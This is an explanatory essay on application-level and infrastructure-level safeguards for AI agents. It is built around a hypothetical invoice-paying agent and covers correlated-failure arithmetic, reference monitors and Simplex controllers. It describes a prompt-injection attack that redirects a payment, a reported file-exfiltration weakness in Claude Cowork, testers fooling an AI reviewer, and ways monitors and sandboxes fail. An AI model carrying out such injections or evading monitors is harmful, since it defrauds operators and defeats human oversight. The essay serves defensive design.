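# Layered protection against AI failure: application safeguards and independent points of intervention

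## What the layers are and where a human can step in

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts can pay an invoice, while a chatbot can only tell an accountant that it is due. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The harness is the software that connects the model to tools, files and accounts and carries out the actions it requests. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. This harness helps the model gather context and use tools, enforces the limits in its settings, prompts a person for approval where those settings require it, and carries work on from one turn to the next.

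Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them, so the organisations that use them want limits. Application-level safeguards are limits that work inside the application, such as an instruction to the model, a filter on what it reads, a monitor that checks its actions, or a prompt that asks an employee to click "approve". Infrastructure-level intervention points are places outside the application where someone can block an action or stop the system whatever the application does. They include the agent's credentials, the network, the computer the agent runs on and the service that supplies the model.

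The difference matters more when an agent can do more. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Some businesses already use agents beyond those limits. Coupa, which sells purchasing software, announced in August 2026 that its agent had assembled batches of 2,395 payments, worth $20.1 million, in its first five weeks of real use. According to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a person or a separate system still has to release the money.

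### One payment, from the model to the bank

An imaginary furniture maker uses an agent to read and pay its suppliers' invoices. The furniture maker is the operator, the organisation that runs the system and is responsible for what it does. A software developer built the application. The company that supplies the model and the one that rents out the computers are platforms.

An invoice for £18,000 arrives from a timber merchant. It is in order except for a line of hidden text in which an attacker instructs the agent to send the money to a different account. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents while they run, uses nearly the same attack as an example. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent has to process.

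The model reads the invoice, including the hidden line, and writes a request to pay £18,000 into the attacker's account. No money has moved yet. The safeguards at this point all work by influencing what the model is likely to write. The model company can train it to recognise planted instructions. The developer can put tags around the invoice that mark it as untrusted, and can instruct the model to treat outside material with suspicion. *A2AS* proposes both. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that such measures shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do.

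The request then reaches the harness, which can carry it out, refuse it or hold it until somebody approves. The developer writes the rules for this, and the operator usually sets the numbers in them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, describes an invoice agent that checks each invoice against the purchase order, the goods receipt and the stored supplier record. It cannot release a payment above a threshold on its own, and it cannot change the supplier record. A comparison with the stored bank details would probably catch the swapped account, provided that ordinary code, not the model, makes the comparison. The threshold may help less, because if the furniture maker has set it at £20,000, this payment falls below it and no clerk sees it.

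To send the payment, the harness has to present a credential (a password, key or token that proves its authority). Whoever issues the credential decides what it allows and can cancel it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) reports that card networks have announced single-purpose tokens for agents, on which the customer can set spending and usage limits. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* describes a live trial for business invoices that goes further by tying the controls to the payment instruction the buyer has already approved. A token that worked only for the timber merchant's usual account would be useless to the attacker. The operator can also keep its main credentials away from the agent. Anthropic does this in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, by giving the agent a token with reduced authority for each session. Cancelling that token leaves the user's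 own access intact.

Next the request crosses a network. The operator, or the cloud company whose machines the agent runs on, can keep a list of permitted destinations and block everything else. That would stop a hijacked agent from sending the company's files to a stranger's server. It doesn't help with the timber invoice, because that request goes to the right bank but names the wrong payee. An outside report showed the same weakness in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Planted instructions could make it upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, because Anthropic's address had to be on the permitted list for the product to work.

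The last safeguard is the furniture maker's bank, which can refuse a payment that everyone before it has let through. *Payment choice, not cards by default*, by TrueLayer, a payments firm with an interest in the method, describes how this can work for consumers. The bank holds limits on the size of a payment, on the total over a period and on how long the permission lasts, and it rejects any payment outside them when the payment is about to be made. An ordinary-looking £18,000 payment may well fall within such limits. A check on the payee is more likely to stop it, and The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce will be won on trust, not automation*, by a sales director at the vendor BPC, urges banks to look for technology that makes such checks. This recommendation isn't evidence that banks already do them well.

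After that the money sits in the attacker's account, and all that anyone can do is try to get it back.

| Stage | What could block the payment | Who holds it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's request | Training against planted instructions; tags around untrusted text; filters | Model company and application developer | Application |
| Harness | Comparison with supplier records; approval prompt; list of permitted tools | Developer builds it, operator sets it | Application |
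| Credential | Spending limit; single-purpose token; cancellation | Operator, or the bank or card network that issues it | Infrastructure |
| Network | List of permitted destinations | Operator or cloud company | Infrastructure |
| Bank | Payment limits; payee check; refusal | Bank | Infrastructure |

Two more intervention points lie beneath the whole route. Whoever controls the computing host can shut the machine down, and the model company can stop serving the agent's requests. Either step would stop all the agent's work, including the timber payment if it had not yet gone out.

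### Where the line between the levels falls

An infrastructure-level intervention point is a safeguard that still works when the model has gone wrong and the harness carries out every command the model generates. The same rule can be an application-level safeguard or an infrastructure-level one, depending on where it is enforced. For example, a sentence in the agent's instructions that forbids changes to supplier records is an application-level safeguard. If the accounts database gives the agent's login read-only access to those records, the rule is enforced at the infrastructure level and holds even when the agent ignores its instructions.

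Some safeguards are harder to assign to a single layer. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, is part of the infrastructure, but the application can make exceptions to it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. Anthropic's engineers point out that a persuasive planted prompt, or a tired user's click, can get that process to run a command without the sandbox.

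A monitor supplied by the platform is also hard to classify. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Codex, a coding agent that works in a sandbox. When the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent approves or denies the request in the user's place. The separation helps because the reviewer only has to judge the request and has no task of its own to finish. But both agents are language models from one company, and the same text may mislead both. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a security guarantee. The monitor belongs with the application-level safeguards, even though a platform company makes it.

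The platform may also run the harness. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI hosts the harness, and the customer's application sends it work and receives results. The harness's rules remain application-level safeguards, because a defect in the harness can disable them. But OpenAI can switch off the hosted service without relying on the customer's application or on those rules working.

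None of these protections is good enough alone, so the usual answer is defence in depth, which means using several protections so that harm follows only if all of them fail. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of this, comparing the defences of hospitals and other hazardous workplaces to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Reason traced the holes to active failures, which are slips and violations by people at work, and to latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier and that may lie dormant for years. A clerk who approved the timber invoice without reading it would commit an active failure, while a £20,000 threshold that nobody has reviewed since installation is a latent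 condition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, use the same picture for AI, with training, safeguards in the product and monitoring after release among the slices. The picture suits accidents better than attacks, because attackers look for the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the metaphor draws attention to randomness and away from deliberate action. The picture also doesn't show how often a single cause opens holes in several slices at once, and the value of a second layer depends on that.

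### What human control requires

Human control over an agent means being able to see what it is doing, stop it before it causes serious harm, and recover afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to build in similar human control points: monitoring and interruption while the agent works, mandatory approval at decision steps, and auditing and reversibility once the task is over.

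Seeing what an agent is doing takes more than keeping a log. The agencies imagine a procurement agent with far more access than it needs. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, takes over the agent's privileges and approves payments. The audit log looks legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity. Part of the agencies' answer is to isolate agents where they cannot write to the logs, but isolation can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic's engineers found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork (a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one) also kept out the security software that customers use to monitor their computers. Administrators could collect event logs later but could not watch live.

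If the furniture maker's finance director notices the swapped account before the bank executes the payment, cancelling the agent's credential may save the money. After that, cancelling it only protects later payments. Typing "stop" to the agent is weaker than cancelling its credential or cutting its connection. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can keep using its tools.

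Recovery depends on what the agent has changed. The furniture maker can restore an altered supplier record from a backup in minutes. Getting £18,000 back from a stranger's account requires at least one other bank to cooperate, and it may fail. The five countries' agencies therefore tell organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

People can exercise these abilities with more or less involvement in the work itself. The most demanding option is for a person to approve each action, as someone may do in the Coupa case by signing off every batch. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* describes a scale from a review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, in which the customer is an "approver" when the AI prepares an action and the customer signs it off. Anthropic's engineers report that people pay less attention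 to each permission prompt as the number grows, and its usage data for Claude Code showed that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts they saw. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most requests may have been harmless, but it leaves a clerk little practice in refusing.

At the next degree, a person watches the agent and can intervene. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a setting where Claude Code shows its whole plan at the start. The user edits and approves the plan once, and can interrupt at any time afterwards. Experienced Claude Code users move toward this style anyway. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users do, and also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Watching works only if the person notices a problem in time and understands what is on the screen. The regulator's scale also has an "observer",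 who monitors outcomes while the AI acts within agreed limits. With a payment, the observer may see the outcome too late to stop it.

Finally, there may be no human review of individual actions. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), considers an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. The customer has consented once, to a standing set of objectives, and nobody confirms each payment. Software agents already do most of their work this way. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 that stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A reviewing agent handled the other 720 and refused seven. Three of the refusals ended with a question to a human.

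A person can be closely involved and still have their decision overridden. If the approval prompt is in the harness, the furniture maker's clerk can stop a payment only if the harness acts on the clerk's answer. If the bank holds every payment to a new account until the clerk confirms it on the bank's own website, the clerk makes the same decision, but a faulty harness can't override it. The agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

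## Why a second layer helps, and how shared causes undo it

Suppose the furniture maker's text filter misses one in ten of the invoices that carry a planted instruction. Engineers call this miss rate the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protection fails when it is needed. The company adds a monitor that reviews each payment request and also misses one in ten. Out of 1,000 bad invoices, 100 get past the filter. If the monitor does as well on those 100 as on any others, it lets ten through, so the attacker succeeds 1% of the time. When layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, which is called the product rule.

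The rule makes a long stack of mediocre protections look very safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten are independent and harm requires all of them to fail, the risk is one in ten billion. They also consider the opposite extreme, in which the ten techniques always fail together. The stack then fails one time in ten, and nine of the techniques add nothing.

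The product rule is a special case of a formula that always holds:

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the filter has missed)

The monitor matters only for the 100 invoices that get past the filter, and those are probably not a typical sample. If it misses 40 of them, the attacker succeeds 4% of the time, even though the monitor still catches 90% of bad invoices overall. A vendor can truthfully advertise the 90%, but the buyer needs the monitor's catch rate on invoices that get past the filter, which here is 60%.

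### How a shared cause sets a floor

If the filter and the monitor run on the same language model, the same text may mislead both, as with Codex and its reviewer. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for generative AI, lists training data, base models, policy categories and infrastructure among the shared elements that make layers fail together.

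The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a manual from 1989, sets out a simple way to put a number on this, the beta-factor model. It divides each component's probability of failure, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every component in the group at once, and the rest belongs to that component alone. Two layers both fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each happens to fail by itself on the same occasion:

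P(both miss) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, β is 0.2. Each layer still misses 10% of bad invoices, with 2 percentage points due to shared causes and 8 due to its own. The chance that both layers miss a bad invoice is 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 2.64%. The attacker therefore succeeds more than two and a half times as often as the product rule predicts.

The furniture maker might respond by buying a better monitor. Suppose the new one reduces the misses that don't come from a shared cause from 8% to 0.8%. The monitor's total miss rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, but the chance that both layers miss falls only to about 2.1%.

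| Case | Shared misses | Filter's own misses | Monitor's own misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| A fifth of misses shared | 2% | 8% | 8% | 2.64% |
| Same, monitor's own misses cut tenfold | 2% | 8% | 0.8% | 2.06% |
| Same, shared misses halved instead | 1% | 8% | 8% | 1.64% |
| All misses shared | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Halving the shared cause helps more than improving the monitor's own performance tenfold. Even a crude independent check that missed 20% of bad invoices would bring the total down to 2%, slightly better than the expensive new monitor. This is why Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails more frequently, if it fails in different conditions from the rest.

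More layers of the same kind don't help much either. *SAGE* proves that as the layers' own misses approach zero, the lowest failure probability that can be guaranteed for the whole stack approaches the probability of the shared cause and goes no lower. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider's safety systems, likewise notes that when two physical barriers are individually good, even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

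*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the beta-factor model to AI agents that check other agents' work. If an agent and its reviewer each miss 10% of faults, and the reviewer is independent, both miss only 1%. Adding reviewers that share a cause of failure can't reduce the joint miss rate below the rate due to that cause, so if that rate exceeds 1%, one independent reviewer is better than any number of them. In the invoice example the shared cause accounts for 2%, so the furniture maker would gain more by replacing its monitor with an independent one than by adding a hundred copies.

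β is hard to estimate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a range of roughly 0.5% to 5% from an industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, for programmable electronics of deliberately different designs. For an AI reviewer from the same model family as the agent it reviews, they assume 90%. At that value, about 9% of bad invoices would get past both the filter and the monitor, and the monitor would hardly be worth running. They chose the 90% for their calculations, and only tests on real systems can replace it with a measured value.

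The model is also rough because it treats the components as interchangeable, which suits a row of identical pumps better than a text filter and a spending limit. It also assumes that a shared cause disables everything in the group. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual notes that power plant records don't support this assumption, so the model is slightly pessimistic for groups of up to three or four components and generally more pessimistic for larger ones. Even with good failure records, choosing between two reasonable assumptions about how the plants ran their tests can change the estimate of common-cause failure by a factor of about two.

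### Why separately built layers still fail together

The furniture maker could try to bring β to zero by buying its filter and monitor from different companies that share no model, data or staff. The filter and monitor would probably still miss the same attacks more often than they would by chance, because some attacks are harder to spot than others.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) analyzed a method in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority answer is used. They showed that even if the teams never communicate, their programs fail independently only if the proportion of programmers whose program would fail is the same for practically every input. They thought this unlikely in most applications.

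A pair of coins can illustrate the effect of a shared cause. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The actual probability is the average of 0.4² and 0.6², which is 26%. It is higher because both coins respond to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

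The gap is much larger when most cases are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose 90% of the planted instructions are clumsy, and each product misses 5% of them. The other 10% are skilful, and each product misses 55%. Both products still have an average miss rate of 10%. The chance that both miss is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or 3.25%, which is worse than the example with a fifth of the misses shared, although these two products have no part in common. In general:

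P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

A third product of the same kind would lower the figure to about 1.7%, while the product rule promises 0.1%.

Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs and calculated how many would be needed for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion runs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. With a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, it would take seventeen. They chose that spread for illustration because hardly any data existed.

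In some of their examples, adding programs eventually makes the majority vote worse, because most programmers get certain inputs wrong. That result doesn't apply to safeguards that can each block a payment alone, because one correct refusal is enough. Adding another layer can't raise the chance that they all miss a bad payment unless it changes how the others behave.

Shared models make the difficulty problem worse. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) considers software that one AI writes and another checks. The chance that a flaw escapes is the product of the two AIs' average failure rates, plus the covariance of those rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together from case to case. Ghanem argues that if both AIs come from the same model family, the flaws the writer tends to produce are the ones that look normal to the checker. He suggests measuring this by dividing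 the rate at which the checker misses the writer's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted by someone else. A ratio of one indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the two tend to fail together.

The ratio can also fall below one. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. What is hard for one method may be easy for the other, so the covariance can be negative and the two programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached the same result for redundant hardware in changing conditions.

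For example, the furniture maker could keep its text filter and use the bank's payee check as the other layer. Half of the attacks use skilfully disguised text. The filter misses 18% of these, but the payee check misses only 2% because it doesn't read the text. The other half use crude text but send the money to an account whose name closely resembles the timber merchant's. The filter misses 2% of these and the payee check misses 18%. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, as before, but only 0.36% get past both. An attacker who learned how both layers worked would combine the skilful text with the similar name, and much of the advantage would disappear.

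The benefit of a second layer therefore depends on how differently the layers work, and having different suppliers is only a rough guide to that. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that protection channels measure different physical quantities, or use different technologies, signal paths, ways of acting or power supplies. For an agent, this favours pairing a model that reads text with a fixed rule about accounts or amounts, provided the rule gets its data from a different source. Layers can also become more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. The same could happen to two filters whose makers both retrain them on the same published collection of attacks.

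A buyer can't tell from any of this how good a particular pair is. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the field in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diverse programs are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement on how much more. Assessing a given system requires measuring how far its failures coincide, which they describe as hard.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

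Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make an AI system behave as people intend. They examine seven, three of which are relatively easy to add to current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer, RLAIF replaces some or all of those raters with another AI, and weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Iterated amplification builds a stronger system by having a person break tasks down for weaker ones. "Scientist AI" is a proposed design that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

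Dung and Mai checked each technique against seven conditions that might defeat it. In one of these, emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in many other areas. In the table, "yes" means that they judge the technique to be exposed to that condition.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Unsafe behaviour in new situations |
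|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

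The three cheap techniques share five weaknesses, mainly because they rely on the same training process, according to Dung and Mai. A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they certainly share is unsafe behaviour in new situations. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

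The comparison can't provide a value for β. A "yes" means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, but that chance could be 2% or 80%, and two techniques can share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. The entries are also judgements from the literature, and some are questionable. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory. They also leave out monitoring and evaluation, and all seven techniques concern how developers build or adjust the model, so the comparison doesn't show whether a credential limit or a network block would fail along with them.

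### The case against adding layers

Some researchers doubt that adding layers of protection makes a system safer, even when the layers are different. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices add parts and connections to systems that are already hard to understand, and so create new ways for small failures to combine. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

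This objection applies most to safeguards that can do more than refuse. A monitor that can approve payments, or log in to every account it watches, gives an attacker another target. A bank that can only decline a payment adds little of that risk, but it does add false alarms. If two layers each wrongly block 2% of honest invoices, the furniture maker will have to sort out nearly 4% of them, and its staff may start looking for ways around the checks.

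The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen worried more about faults that nobody sees. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) points out that breaching one of a system's several defences usually has no visible effect. People under pressure to save money and effort therefore weaken the defences one by one, each unaware of what the others have done. The furniture maker's accounts team might raise the approval threshold in the same year that the IT department lets the network list lapse, and payments would continue as normal.

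The usual remedy is to test each layer separately. According to the nuclear manual, if a protection breaks silently at a steady rate λ and someone tests it every T months, the chance that it is broken when needed is about λT/2. A switch for cancelling the agent's credentials that breaks at a rate of 1% a month would be broken about 6% of the time with yearly tests and 0.5% with monthly ones. Alternating the tests of two similar protections also helps, because when either one passes, that is evidence that no shared fault has disabled both. Testing is better at finding broken switches than at changing the incentives that Rasmussen described, and somebody still has to act on the results.

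The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that people behave differently when they know a backup exists. For example, a clerk who trusts the bank's payee check may read invoices less carefully. But in a 1987 study of aircraft carriers, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts had concluded that crews who constantly check one another's work help make such dangerous operations reliable.

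Simple arithmetic suggests that a second check rarely stops being worthwhile just because it makes the first checker careless. If the clerk and the bank each miss 10%, and the clerk's miss rate triples once the bank is also checking, together they miss 3%, far less than the 10% the careful clerk missed alone. This assumes that the clerk's misses are independent of the bank's. Ghanem notes that a person who sees a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check, so the clerk should decide before seeing the monitor's verdict.

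Sagan's other warning, that organisations that feel safer may take on more risk, is harder to answer. If the furniture maker responds to a tenfold cut in its miss rate by letting the agent handle ten times as many invoices, it will lose money to fraud as often as before. If it also raises the £20,000 approval threshold, each loss can be larger.

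## What an intervention point must satisfy to guarantee a stop

Two layers that fail separately make harm less likely, but they don't guarantee that anyone can stop the agent. Computer scientists studied such guarantees in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The Air Force worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account might write a program to seize control of the machine.

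*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building secure computers around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a program's attempts to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must check every attempt, the programs it supervises must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

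An agent that has read a planted instruction is like the Air Force's malicious user, because it has a valid login and an attacker is choosing its requests. The furniture maker could therefore put a reference monitor between its agent and its bank. Suppose this payment gate is a short program on a separate computer that holds the bank credential and sends a payment only if the account matches the supplier record and the amount is within a limit.

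### Anderson's requirements applied to a payment

The gate checks every payment only if the agent has no other way to move money. If a copy of the bank credential is on the agent's computer and the agent can run commands there, it can contact the bank directly with a few lines of code. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents, notes that a monitor attached to an agent's tools covers only the actions the agent declares. *Kairos* instead puts the monitor on the host computer, where data enters and leaves, and closes every other channel.

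Some routes to a payment don't require the agent to contact the bank. The agent could change the timber merchant's account number in the supplier record and wait for the monthly payment run, or email a clerk to ask for an urgent transfer. The company has to look for every way the agent could cause a payment, including through other people and programs.

Anderson allowed some programs to go unchecked by the monitor, but those programs then become part of the security mechanism and must be as tamper-proof and easy to analyse as the monitor. A payroll program that can bypass the monitor would therefore need the same scrutiny.

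The agent must be unable to alter the gate's code or the data it relies on. An agent that can edit the supplier record can get an attacker's account approved without changing the gate's code. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, gives a similar example, in which a compromised directory supplies the wrong address and the monitor correctly follows its rule for looking up addresses.

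Anderson showed how a real system could fail all three requirements. The hardware of the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read and write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly. A large harness that changes every week would probably fail for similar reasons.

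The monitor must be small enough to analyse completely, because testing can't prove that it has no flaws. Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups of experts who try to break into a system, because a failed attempt proves only that this team didn't find a way in. Analysts can check every case in a short program that compares account numbers, but not in a language model that judges whether an invoice looks suspicious.

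Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on a paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, gives a rough formula for the advantage of simplicity:

Chance of running without failure for time t = e^(−kCt/E)

Here C is the software's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. If the gate is a hundredth as complex as the harness and gets a tenth of the effort, it fails a tenth as often. The formula is an assumption chosen for its convenient form, but it shows why a modest amount of effort may produce more reliability in a small gate than in a large harness.

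Two recent designs show how hard it is to combine full coverage with simplicity. Both observe system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks each call before it takes effect, but a language model decides the cases the prepared rules don't cover. When the model allows access to one resource, it can also extend the permission to a parent resource and everything under it, such as from one file to the whole folder that contains it. The design has broad coverage, but nobody can fully verify its decisions.

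*Tether* (2026) separates interpreting what an agent does from deciding whether to allow it. It is for agents that type commands into a terminal, where a command's name may not reveal its effects. One component translates the observed system calls into plain actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and a separate policy engine, backed by mathematical proofs, applies the rules to those actions. The proofs don't show that the translation is right, so an upload that the first component mistakes for a copy could still get through.

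The reference monitor also depends on reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware, all of which Anderson left outside the concept. If a thief logs in as the finance director and raises the payment limit, the gate will apply the new limit as designed.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a gate that meets all of Anderson's requirements can enforce only certain kinds of rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out the limits of monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done in other circumstances.

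Schneider proved that the monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run of the program breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run breaks the rule, no later step can undo the violation. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, which roughly means that a particular bad thing never happens.

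"Never pay an account that isn't in the supplier record" is a safety property, because the violation happens at a definite moment and the gate can block the payment just before it. "Every supplier eventually gets paid" isn't a safety property, because however late a payment is, the company could still make it tomorrow, so the monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule. In Schneider's example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller can stop working and never deliver.

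Stopping an agent can't prevent it from missing a deadline. An agent breaks the rule "pay every invoice within 30 days" at a definite moment, but if it is halted before then, the deadline still passes and the invoice is still unpaid. Schneider therefore also requires that the monitor be able to prevent the step that would break the rule. A gate that receives payment data only from the bank's daily statement can't do this, however good its rule is, because the statement lists payments that have already been made.

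A monitor can't determine from a single run whether an agent's messages leak a secret, because that depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to send any message after it has read a confidential file. This rule also blocks harmless messages, and it prevents leaks only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system.

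A monitor can't determine intent from a payment request either. A request to pay the timber merchant at a new account looks the same whether the merchant has changed banks or an attacker has supplied the account number. *Kairos* accepts that an operator can't specify intent fully in advance, so a monitor that can only approve or block requests will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. The furniture maker can choose which error it prefers by making the rule stricter or looser.

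A gate can hold a payment as well as allow or refuse it. Suppose the company wants no money to leave before the warehouse confirms delivery, but the agent often submits the payment first. A monitor that can only halt would have to stop the agent each time. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives enforces the same rule without stopping legitimate work, though it can't ensure that the delivery arrives. *Kairos* is built around this ability to hold actions, which lets a monitor enforce strictly more rules than one that can only allow or halt.

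Schneider's analysis also supports using several gates. Several halting monitors working on the same program together enforce all of their rules, and forbidding more actions never breaks a safety property. A company can therefore give the payee check to one component and the spending limit to another. But a gate that blocks every payment also satisfies every safety property, even though it is useless. No gate can enforce a rule that nobody wrote, a limit that *Agenra* acknowledges in its own monitor.

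### A simple controller behind a complex one

Halting works when the system can safely do nothing. An aeroplane in flight can't, so it needs another controller to take over. Sha's Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance because part of the evidence for safety comes from checks made while the system is running.

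Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting a list. The system uses a fast program that is too complicated to verify, and keeps a slow one that is simple enough to prove correct as a backup. The fast program can rearrange the items but can't add, remove or change any, and the system checks that its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and the proof would still hold if a person did the fast sorting by hand.

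In a physical system, nobody may be able to tell whether a particular command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to determine. If it could, the system carries out the command, even though it may be a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

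The switch to the simple controller has to happen before the system reaches its limit. Foo compares this to a car that must brake well before it reaches a wall. Engineers therefore calculate a smaller recovery region, from which the simple controller can still bring the system back without crossing the limit. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the complex controller can operate only within the certified recovery region. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small region, the switch will often interrupt the complex controller when nothing is wrong.

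The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the complex one does, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises. For the furniture maker, it could be a fixed program that pays wages, rent and tax to known accounts and queues every other invoice for a clerk. It would be slower than the agent and could not handle unusual invoices, but the company could keep running.

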